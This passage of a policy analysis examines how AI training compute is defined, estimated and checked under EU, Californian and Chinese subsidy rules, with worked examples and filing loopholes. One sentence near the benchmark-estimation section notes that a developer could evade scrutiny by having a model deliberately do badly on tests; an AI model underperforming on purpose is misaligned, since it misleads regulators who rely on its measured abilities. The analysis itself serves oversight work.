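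Erben and colleagues count the compute a teacher model uses to generate answers, because the answers depend on the model being trained, but they don't count the compute used to train the teacher. This reasoning works when the teacher responds to what the student has just produced. But when the teacher labels a fixed set of texts once, the developer can store the labels and reuse them for other students, and the study excludes synthetic data because it can be reused in this way.

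Reward models grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes the compute used to train them, and Erben and colleagues count only the compute a finished reward model uses for grading. Some training steps use very little compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the model as a whole, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They warn that steps using this little compute can greatly improve particular skills that matter for safety, so they would let the authority ask for figures below the 20 per cent line.

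In reinforcement learning, most of the compute may go into producing attempts rather than learning from them. For AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go, Erben and colleagues estimated that the search for a single move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took 10^11. A developer who counted only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99 per cent of the compute. Under the study's second question, the search counts toward the total because the positions were useful only to the program as it stood at that moment.

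A developer can change its total by reorganising the work. In the Tülu example, Erben and colleagues class the model's own stored answers as reusable data and exclude the compute that produced them. A developer could therefore freeze its model, generate and save a large batch of answers, and train on them afterwards. If generating answers took 1.6 × 10^24 of the invented model's 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, this would cut its total under the JRC criteria from 8 × 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that alternated quickly between generating answers and training on them would have to count the compute for both.

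### Runs that failed

The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission and the JRC experts all exclude failed or exploratory runs, for slightly different reasons. The Forum reasons that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from a discarded branch. The Commission exempts compute that improved the model only through what people learnt from it.

Casper and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train several models with different settings and keep the best. A developer that trains four candidates at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each uses 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but counts only 8 × 10^24 under the Forum's rule. This is the same method as generating a hundred samples and keeping ten, where the Commission counts all hundred. It is unclear whether the Commission's exemption for human lessons covers rejected candidates, since picking the best of four models requires no lesson.

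Counting every failure is difficult because research is rarely for only one model. Casper and colleagues give no formula for dividing an experiment's compute among, for example, three later models that it improved. They accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and rely on developers to explain their choices in an itemised report.

A developer can also label a run as abandoned but use its parameters as the starting point for the final run. The Commission counts the compute from both runs in that case. To enforce this, an auditor would need to trace the saved copies of the model back through every run.

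### Models made from other models

Developers can merge several trained models into one by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues count the compute of any shared base model once, then add the additional compute used for each version. For example, if five specialised versions each used an additional 10^24 FLOP on top of a base model that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 11 × 10^24 FLOP.

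A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any given word. Developers usually train the sub-networks together and count the compute of those that were active. If a developer instead assembles the model from existing ones, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest, because they expect the combination to use abilities the parts already have. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then make a model that counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although training them took 9 × 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds up the compute of all ten. Erben and colleagues admit that their approach could hide compute, but recommend it because it is practical, until there is evidence that developers exploit it.

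The Forum treats the parts of a system as one model if they were trained together, even partly, and counts all the resulting compute toward that model's total. Parts that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, have separate totals. When several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the Forum recommends that the developer report only the best one, about every six months. The developer may use its own benchmarks to decide which is best, so a variant with an unusual and dangerous skill could go unreported if its average scores were lower.

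The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute, though it calls this rule indicative and keeps the right to judge each case. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, above the 10^25 notification threshold, but the addition is just under a third, so neither company has to notify anyone. If the original developer had done the same fine-tuning itself, or hired the other company to do it, the work would have counted toward its own model and put it over the threshold. If the second company had added 3.1 × 10^24 instead, it would have become a provider, and its total would have been over the threshold because the Commission counts the compute used to train the parameters a developer starts from.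 The one-third rule thus creates another notch, where slightly more compute can trigger new obligations.

If the second company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This fallback can be much stricter. If the original took 4 × 10^25, a third is 1.3 × 10^25, so a company that adds 5 × 10^24 avoids the duties if it can estimate the original's compute, but not if it has to use the fallback. The second company therefore gains from a high estimate, while the original's developer gains from a low one.

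When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to use as much as a third of the original model's training compute. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, a developer that downloads an open model does not count the compute used to develop it. The principles do not settle how regulators should treat someone who builds on an open model that was already above the threshold.

### Safety training

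Casper and colleagues exempt work that only reduces risks, such as filtering abusive images out of the data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. They fear that developers near a threshold would otherwise do less of this work to save compute. Erben and colleagues warn against excluding safety training because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and it is often hard to tell whether a run counts as safety training. The Commission exempts safety tests, which leave the model unchanged, but has no exemption for safety training.

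If the rule exempted safety work, the hypothetical developer would need to relabel 1.2 of its 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning as safety work to reduce its total from 11 to 9.8 × 10^24. This would be easy because the same run may teach a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues ask for an auditable justification that the work had no effect on capabilities, but a developer could provide one only by training the model with and without that work, which takes more compute. The JRC experts have the stronger argument, at least for large runs. Safety training that takes very little compute hardly affects the total, so developers have little reason to skip it even without an exemption.

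### The same boundary under a subsidy

If the government pays for each FLOP, developers will argue for the widest definition. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, which close most loopholes in a threshold, the hypothetical developer would be paid for its 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of abandoned runs, and for any others it chose to start and abandon. Developers would still have an incentive to inflate the total under a narrower definition. Under the JRC study's merging rule, a claimant could train a worthless variant using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, blend it into the final model at a weight of 1 per cent, and count all of its compute.

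The exemption for public data gives a developer that wants a low total a reason to publish its dataset, but it also gives a developer that collects a subsidy a reason to keep the dataset private. If the developer sells the private dataset to two other companies, each can count the compute used to generate it. This double counting is harmless under a threshold, but under a subsidy the government may pay for the same compute twice.

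Developers can also gain financially from the error margins. The Commission calculates its 30 per cent margin from the reported figure, so a developer that used 10 units could report up to 14.3 and stay within the margin. The guidelines require developers to believe their estimates, but an authority would have trouble proving that a developer did not.

Paying developers for efficiency also rewards narrow counting. Suppose the invented developer reported 12.5 × 10^24 FLOP for one model under the widest rules, then trains a second model in the same way but counts it by the JRC criteria. The reported total falls to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, an apparent saving of 36 per cent.

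An authority can detect that sort of change only if it sees a breakdown of the total. A developer that notifies the Commission has to give its total to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption. If the report listed pre-training, data generation, reinforcement learning and abandoned runs separately, an authority could recalculate the total under whichever definition applied.

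## Estimating training compute, and how far reported figures can be trusted

Developers calculate training compute rather than measure it directly, using either the chips that ran the training or the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues stress that both calculations give only approximations, because driver settings and the software that translates a program into chip instructions also affect how many operations the chips carry out.

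### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × H × L × U

Training compute can be estimated as C = N × H × L × U, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the job achieves. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 60 days at 35 per cent utilisation, perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

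A developer routinely records the number of chips and the running time, and the manufacturer publishes each chip's peak performance. Utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve, is harder to determine because the time they spend waiting for data varies from run to run. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the research group fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. For someone who knows only the chips and the running time, the wider range makes the highest estimate of total compute three times the lowest.

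A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the length roughly doubles the operations per second. The datasheet for NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator that many developers used for large runs in 2024, lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. An auditor who uses the wrong figure will be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical language model trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they had used the chip's specialised cores, and those details alone could change the compute estimate fourfold.

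Two jobs with different number formats may also share a chip, and the chip's utilisation reading doesn't separate them. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format, which overstates the total. That is cautious for a safety threshold, but a scheme that paid per FLOP would overpay, and a claimant could nearly double the estimate by running a small 8-bit job alongside 16-bit training.

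The method works for any training technique, because every technique has to run on chips. For the same reason, it can't separate the compute that a rule counts from the compute it excludes, unless the developer keeps the two on different machines. It also misses work done on other companies' hardware, such as when a developer pays to generate training data with a rival's model.

### Counting from the model

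The parameter-based estimate needs no information about chips:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, not chips. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting a token twice if the model processes it twice.

The 6 is approximately the number of operations needed per parameter to train on one token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, which traces the error back through the model, the chip does two more multiply-and-add steps with the parameter, which take four operations. One passes the error to the previous layer, and the other works out how much the parameter contributed to the error and adds the result to a total for the current batch of text. The chip updates the parameter only once per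 batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens, so the update adds almost nothing per token.

The count treats a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Epoch AI counts this way because chip makers do, but some researchers count the pair as one. A developer that switched to the one-operation convention would halve its reported total without changing any other number.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters that are active for each token. For example, training a model that uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters at a time on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times as much and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Some chips can also skip parameters that engineers have set to zero, and Erben and colleagues exclude these too. If a developer freezes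 part of a model, each frozen parameter takes four operations instead of six, because the chip no longer calculates that parameter's share of the error.

Long texts cause an error in the other direction, because the simple formula, 6ND, leaves out the work of comparing each token with others in the same passage. This work per token grows in proportion to the length of the passage. NVIDIA's guide to testing chips on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens, which is 9 per cent more than 6ND gives. At 131,000 tokens, the missing work would be about 1.4 times the 6ND figure, so the formula would miss more than half of the compute. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

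Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. If they recompute everything, the forward pass runs twice and the total rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight, a third more. The Commission excludes these repeated calculations, and Casper and colleagues object that developers could exploit this exclusion, among others. An estimate based on measured chip activity includes the repeated calculations and 6ND does not, so an honest developer's two figures can differ by a third for this reason alone.

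A more doubtful adjustment is to lower the coefficient of 6 for BitNet, a research design that stores each parameter in a single bit. Erben and colleagues suggest it could fall as low as 0.16, based on energy use. A multiplication and addition takes 0.20 picojoules in BitNet and 7.66 in a normal 16-bit model, about 38 times as much, and 6 divided by 38 is 0.16. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and they also recommend counting operations equally in every number format. With the lower coefficient, a developer could use 10^26 FLOP by the usual count and report 2.7 × 10^24. California's definition leaves less room for this argument because it counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

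### Llama 3.1 405B as a worked example

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is far from the frontier now, but Meta published enough about it to try both methods. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a dense model, meaning that all 405 billion parameters are active for every token. Meta said it trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, using over 16,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Their detailed calculation, which allows for the roughly 5 per cent of training that used passages of 131,000 tokens, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple estimate is about 6 per cent too low.

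Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, that many hours could have produced at most 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. The two parameter-based totals imply a utilisation of 35 or 37 per cent, well within the usual range. Using the 8-bit peak would give about 18 per cent, which is low enough to suggest that someone had used the wrong format.

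| Method | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6ND with 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 |
| NVIDIA's figure per passage, applied to all tokens | 4.1 |
| Chip-hours, assuming 20 to 60 per cent utilisation | 2.2 to 6.6 |

Notes on a 2024 talk by Meta's Pavan Balaji, published as *Llama 3.1*, give an achieved speed of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 38 to 43 per cent of peak, depending on the set-up. The speed inferred from the chip-hours is a little lower, perhaps because some of those hours were spent on restarts or slower stages.

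A plausible utilisation is weaker evidence of accurate reporting than it looks. A developer with the same chip-hours as Meta could have left 40 per cent of its tokens out of the report, or claimed 70 per cent more than it used, and still shown a plausible utilisation (21 per cent in the first case, just under 60 in the second). The model card also covers two smaller models, and the total for all three is 39.3 million chip-hours. Attributing all of those hours to the largest model would inflate its hardware-based figure by 27 per cent.

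### How closely the two methods agree

In a 2022 study that Erben and colleagues cite, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the two methods typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. A comparison of 23 models in Epoch AI's database found that the methods typically differed by a factor of 1.4. A gap of that size is tolerable for checking a model against a threshold but not for calculating a payment, and it exceeds the Commission's 30 per cent margin. The developers of those 23 models had chosen to publish the details and had little reason to distort them.

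Erben and colleagues prefer that regulators use the hardware method. It is simple, covers any technique, and doesn't require developers to hand over their architecture and dataset size, which they usually guard more closely than their chip use. A cloud company could also confirm part of the estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it can, because an outsider estimating from hardware usually has to guess the utilisation. They disagree because a regulator can ask for the utilisation records and Epoch can't.

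Those records need care, though. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the model itself. NVIDIA's formula takes the FLOP that the model theoretically needs for a batch of text and divides it by what the chips could have done in the time the batch took. Over a whole run, this becomes

U = (6 × parameters × tokens) / (chips × peak speed × time)

If a developer puts this U into the hardware formula, the chips, speed and time cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two estimates then agree whatever the developer did, because they are the same calculation. Erben and colleagues list this kind of utilisation figure among the records that developers should provide. To make a real comparison, a regulator would need utilisation measured from the chips' activity. Otherwise it would have to assume a range for U and accept the threefold band.

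The study's annex also recommends that developers calculate both estimates and report their harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. A developer can therefore lower the reported figure substantially by understating just one estimate. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and its hardware-based estimate is honest. If it leaves out 29 per cent of the tokens, its parameter-based estimate falls to 8.5 × 10^24. The harmonic mean is then just under 10^25, and the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the gap one expects from honest developers.

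Erben and colleagues treat a gap between the two estimates as implausible, and so as evidence of non-compliance, only when one is more than ten times the other. Because they combine the estimates with a harmonic mean, this tolerance could hide a very large run. A developer that honestly reported 4.8 × 10^25 from its chips and falsely reported 4.9 × 10^24 from its model would have a combined figure of 8.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and the gap would be within the tenfold limit. Erben and colleagues do say that the regulator could ask for a fuller justification of each estimate, and a sensible official would do so here. They are cautious because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to fraud. That explains why they don't set the limit at 1.5 times, but not why they set it at ten. A tenfold gap might be a fair standard for an accusation,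 but a gap of more than twofold is already a good reason to ask questions, which a developer can easily answer if the cause is recomputation or long passages.

### What developers still publish

Outsiders can make these comparisons for fewer and fewer models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main model. Nine items concern compute, including the amount used in the final run, the total with experiments, the hardware, the duration and the energy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

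The fall in the average somewhat exaggerates the change, because Wan and colleagues also revised the list of items and added newly scored companies, such as xAI and Alibaba. But some companies stopped disclosing information they used to give. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it was still among the three highest scorers. Meta's score dropped by 29 points. The company released no technical report for Llama 4, the successor to the model in the example above, and Google was late in publishing its documents for Gemini 2.5 (Stanford University, 2025).

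Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most compute-intensive recent models. An outsider therefore lacks the parameter count (N) and dataset size (D) needed for the parameter formula, and the training time (L) needed for the hardware formula. Stanford HAI still charts a steady rise in training compute because, it says, researchers can estimate it independently. It acknowledges that it can't fully support its comparison of American and Chinese models for recent years, because American developers have not reported their compute directly.

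### What outsiders can work out

Most of those independent estimates come from Epoch AI, which gives each one a confidence grade. There is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the highest grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the lowest. A model with a highest-grade estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a good estimate can't establish whether a model near the EU's threshold is above it.

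In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine estimates as high-precision and gave no number for eight models. Its reasons for including a model varied widely.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of chips and training time |
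| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Reported training cost and a cloud company's prices |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remark that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" |
| o3 | None | Probable size of the underlying model and OpenAI's resources |

The remark about cost put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. For Inflection-2.5, Epoch AI listed a higher figure than the developer's own statement implied. Inflection said it had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch listed the model at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection's previous model, for which the company had announced that amount. That is a reasonable guess, but a more efficient training method could also explain the better performance.

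Epoch identified another 22 models that were probably below the line but might not be. The May 2026 count mentioned earlier found only about eighteen models above it. A model's training compute doesn't fall after training, so Epoch must have revised its estimates or its criteria in between. Forecasts based on Epoch's data are subject to the same uncertainty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses the data to predict how many models will exceed each threshold by 2028. Erben and colleagues used it to predict the number above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their intervals run from 25 models to 2,007.

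When a developer discloses neither the chips nor the data it used, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each standard benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with most errors between 1.1 and 5 times. The method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator who relied on it would have wrongly placed that model above the EU's threshold.

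The method does not cover reasoning models such as o1, because they also get better scores by using more compute while they answer. It also overstates the training compute of newer models if developers have become more efficient since they trained the models used to draw the curves. New data could correct this, but developers would have to disclose the compute of their newest models.

Erben and colleagues propose using the same relationship to catch under-reporting, by having the regulator investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This is a useful way to choose whom to examine under a threshold. It would work badly for a scheme that pays for efficiency, because such a scheme rewards good performance on little compute, so every deserving applicant would look suspicious. A developer could also evade the check by training or instructing a model to do badly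 on a test, which lowers the compute that a regulator infers.

### What the law makes developers file

Regulators in the EU are much better placed than Epoch. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to demonstrate this. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation covering the model's design, the compute and time used to train it, and its known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this to the AI Office on request, even if the model is below the threshold, though the Act exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Article 91 gives the Commission a general power to request documents and information. An official who doubts a reported figure of 9 × 10^24 can therefore ask how many chips, hours, parameters and tokens it is based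 on.

The Act doesn't define when a developer "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that this happens when the developer commits its chips to the main run, up to two weeks before the run starts, after small trial runs have settled the design. They recommend a notification then, a more detailed one when training ends and another when the model is final. A regulator could check these filings against each other. The first reflects what the developer planned and booked, so if a developer announces 2 × 10^25 in March and reports 9 × 10^24 in July, the regulator could ask it to explain the difference. This check wouldn't catch a developer that never expected to file, or one that planned the false figure from the start.

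California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute, so a state official who doubted that a model was below 10^26 operations would have no published figure to check.

### When the documents agree

A regulator that has both estimates can run a concordance check, which compares two or more estimates of the same quantity to see whether they agree. Erben and colleagues point out that under-reporting becomes harder with each estimate that has to match. The regulator can add its own estimate, for example by working back from the energy the run used, which a later section covers. Casper and colleagues propose separate legal thresholds for money and compute, so that one measure can reveal an error or fraud in the other. Cost is also useful when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the developer may not know how much compute they took but does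 know what it paid.

Comparing the two estimates will catch careless lies and honest mistakes, such as a wrong number format or a forgotten stage of training, but it won't catch a careful lie. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s for 67 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Both formulas give 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer changes only two numbers in its documents, reporting 4,500 chips and 7.5 trillion tokens, both formulas give 9 × 10^24. The running time and utilisation still look normal, and the estimates agree to within a few per cent. If the regulator also asks for the energy used, the developer can multiply the real figure by 0.45 to match.

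Documents that agree with one another can all be false, because one person can write them all, as the Hong Kong investigators allege happened with the voucher claims. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect such fraud, and say the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to do so. They suggest that developers file averages instead of logs for each chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour and the full logs would be unwieldy. But three averages would be far easier to forge than 10,000 consistent chip logs with their failures and restarts. A regulator could accept the averages and reserve the right to request the logs for a few hundred chips it picks at random.

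Employees can also provide evidence that doesn't come from the company's management. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels through which staff of AI developers and cloud companies can report violations. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which is meant to protect people who report violations, to breaches of the Act. A false chip count is hard to hide from the people who run the cluster. If forty of them know the real number, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the lie, the chance that at least one does is 55 per cent. By the earlier inequality, a fine of a little over 80 per cent of the gain, on top of repayment, would then deter the company. The true chance is probably lower, because employees who own shares in the company lose money if it gets caught, and colleagues tend to keep quiet for the same reasons,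 so their decisions aren't independent.

Staff can report a lie only if they recognise it. An engineer would notice that the company had declared 4,500 chips when 10,000 were running, but would be much less likely to know that someone in the legal department had classed a third of the reinforcement learning as failed experiments.

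## How Chinese cities check the compute they subsidise

Chinese local governments already pay out money through compute vouchers based on compute figures that companies report themselves. China's economic planning agency began encouraging the vouchers after a meeting in December 2023, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. In January 2026, eight central ministries mentioned them as a policy tool in a guideline on AI in manufacturing, as Sun (2026) reports in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*.

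### What the vouchers refund

北京市经信局's *算力券政策申报说明*, the Beijing economy bureau's guide for applicants, sorts claimants into four tiers and allows a company to apply in only one. The most generous tier is for AI research institutes, which can recover up to half of their rental costs. Liaoning, a north-eastern province that launched its vouchers in October 2026, refunds up to 30 per cent, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经, *辽宁省算力券政策落地*, 2026). Jiangxi, in the south-east, refunds up to 20 per cent under provincial rules in force since August (江西省发展改革委, *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*, 2026). Shenzhen's science bureau covers up to half the bill, or 60 per cent for start-ups (深圳市科技创新局, 2026).

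| Programme | Share of rental refunded, at most | Cap per claimant (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, AI research institutes | 50% | 30 million |
| Beijing, large industrial projects | 20% | 5 million |
| Beijing, open-source projects | 20% | 1 million |
| Beijing, newly registered models | 10% | 300,000 |
| Shenzhen | 50% (start-ups 60%) | 10 million |
| Liaoning | 30% | 2 million a year |
| Jiangxi | 20% | 1 million a year |

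A typical voucher was worth $140,000 to $200,000 in 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which considers them too small to pay for training large general-purpose models. That no longer holds for Beijing's largest subsidies. An institute that collects the full 30 million yuan has spent at least 60 million yuan (about $9 million) on chips. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, $9 million buys about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold.

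Sun puts Shenzhen's first batch, in March 2025, at nearly 200 million yuan for about 40 firms. Shanghai's yearly total has reached 600 million yuan, according to *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

Two of these programmes have notches, or minimum spending levels for a subsidy. Beijing's tier for large industrial projects requires compute contracts worth at least 20 million yuan. A company that needs only 18 million yuan of compute gets nothing from this tier, but if it rents another 2 million yuan of chips it can claim up to 4 million back. Liaoning requires a company to spend at least 250,000 yuan a year, so one that needs 200,000 yuan of compute can spend 50,000 more and claim up to 75,000. Neither company has to lie, because the extra rental is real even though it isn't needed.

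Some cities reportedly subsidise compute at a higher rate when it runs on Chinese chips. Sun writes that the Yizhuang development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost when a firm uses domestic chips and 30 per cent otherwise, and that Hangzhou refunds 30 and 20 per cent. But the zone's guide to claims for the first half of 2026, 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), offers up to 30 per cent whatever the chip, with a cap of 20 million yuan a year. The higher rate may belong to a different or earlier programme. Wherever a city does pay a higher rate, a claimant has a reason to misreport the make of its chips, since a difference of ten percentage points on a bill of 10 million yuan is worth 1 million yuan.

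Yizhuang also offers companies that work on making inference more efficient a refund of 30 per cent of their chip rental, up to 20 million yuan, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026). The refund depends on how many chips a company rents, not on the efficiency it achieves, so below the cap, a company that reached the same efficiency with half the rental would get half the money.

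### What a Shanghai claimant has to file

Shanghai's economy commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), invited claims on 30 April 2026 and published the forms. They ask for far more technical detail than Beijing's.

The first part of the file is a special audit report on the claimant's spending. The claimant hires an accounting firm to write it, and the firm checks the claimant's books, contracts and bank statements. The report lists each supplier and chip type separately and attaches the contracts, expense records, bank receipts and the supplier's settlement statements. Only chip rental counts, not storage, networking or security services, and the auditors approve the amount net of value-added tax. An auditor who follows the commission's template will establish that the claimant paid a supplier for 128 chips, but the template covers only spending and doesn't require the auditor to check what the chips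 were used for.

The claimant's legal representative also signs a declaration that all the documents are true, that no other city money has paid for the same costs, and that the company used everything it rented for its own AI models or applications. A separate form lists the core research staff and whether each is a current employee who pays tax in Shanghai. This makes fraud harder for a shell company, which would have to fake staff and their tax records.

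The technical part is a list of computing jobs. For each one the claimant enters:

- the chip type and the number of chips
- the name of the job, the model's parameter count and the amount of data in tokens
- the start and end times, to the second
- the resulting card-days (one chip for one day)
- the name of the log file that recorded the job

Claimants bring the log files to the review, along with software for searching them. Reviewers can pick any row, and the claimant must find the matching entry in the log, with the same times, job name, chip type and number of chips.

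These spot checks will catch a claimant that invented rows without logs to match, but they are weaker against one that also forged the logs. The example logs in the form are text files from Slurm, a common program for assigning chips to jobs, and a short script can produce such a file with consistent times. The claimant keeps the files and supplies the search software, so everything the reviewers see comes through the claimant.

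Beijing asks for less detail. Its table on compute use has fields for the project's name, cost in yuan, start date and a short description, but none for chips, tokens or running times. The supplier's settlement statement must give the amount of compute used. For open-source projects, Beijing is trying a system in which the cloud platform hosting the project, rather than the developer, sends the city the usage records and contracts. The city pays the developer after checking them.

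### Testing Shanghai's sample entries

The commission filled in a few example rows of the job list. The first is for a training job named MOE-Step-1, which uses 72 A800 chips from 1 January to 20 February 2025, a total of 50.88 days or 3,663 card-days. The model is listed as "8*7B", meaning a mixture-of-experts model with eight sub-networks of 7 billion parameters each, and the data total 5 billion tokens.

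These entries are enough to compare the two estimates of training compute from the previous section. The A800 is a version of NVIDIA's A100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, 3,663 card-days could deliver

3,663 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The parameter-based estimate, 6ND, depends on how many of the eight sub-networks work on each token. If all of them do, N is 56 billion and the job needed

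6 × 56 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^9 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

which is 1.7 per cent of what the chips could have done. If two of the eight do, as is common in this kind of model, N is 14 billion and utilisation falls to 0.4 per cent. Both figures are far below the usual 20 to 60 per cent. The other four rows give similar results.

| Job in the sample form | Parameters | Tokens | Card-days | Utilisation implied by 6ND |
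|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOE-Step-1 | 8 × 7 billion | 5 billion | 3,663 | 0.4 to 1.7% |
| MOE-Step-2 | 8 × 7 billion | 5 billion | 1,581 | 1.0 to 3.9% |
| llamapro-1 | 9 billion | 25 billion | 1,523 | 3.3% |
| llamapro-2 | 9 billion | 25 billion | 1,809 | 2.8% |
| MOE-Step-3 | 8 × 7 billion | 5 billion | 1,614 | 1.0 to 3.9% |

An official made up these entries to show applicants how to complete the form, so the low figures are not evidence of fraud, and the model may never have existed. Even in a real claim, low figures could have an innocent cause. D has to count every pass over the training data, but the form has a column only for the amount of data. If the developer trained on the same 5 billion tokens twelve times, the first job would reach 20 per cent with all sub-networks active. With two active, it would take 47 passes. Time that the chips spent generating text or running tests would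 also lower the figure, because 6ND covers only training.

The example suggests that whoever wrote it did not expect reviewers to make this comparison. The form collects the data needed for a concordance check, but the claimant has to calculate only the ratio of card-days used to card-days rented. In the sample, the company rented 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days. The five jobs total 10,190 card-days, and the form shows a use rate of 88.46 per cent. A chip counts as used for as long as a job occupies it, however little it computes. If the 72 chips in the first row had sat idle for seven weeks with a job open on them, the rate would be the same.

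The job list does let a reviewer add up the chips in use at any moment and compare the total with the number in the contract. In the sample, the first two mixture-of-experts jobs take 72 chips, the llamapro jobs running alongside them take the other 56, and the last job starts on all 128 only after the rest have ended. Padding the list with extra jobs would often push the total above the contracted number.

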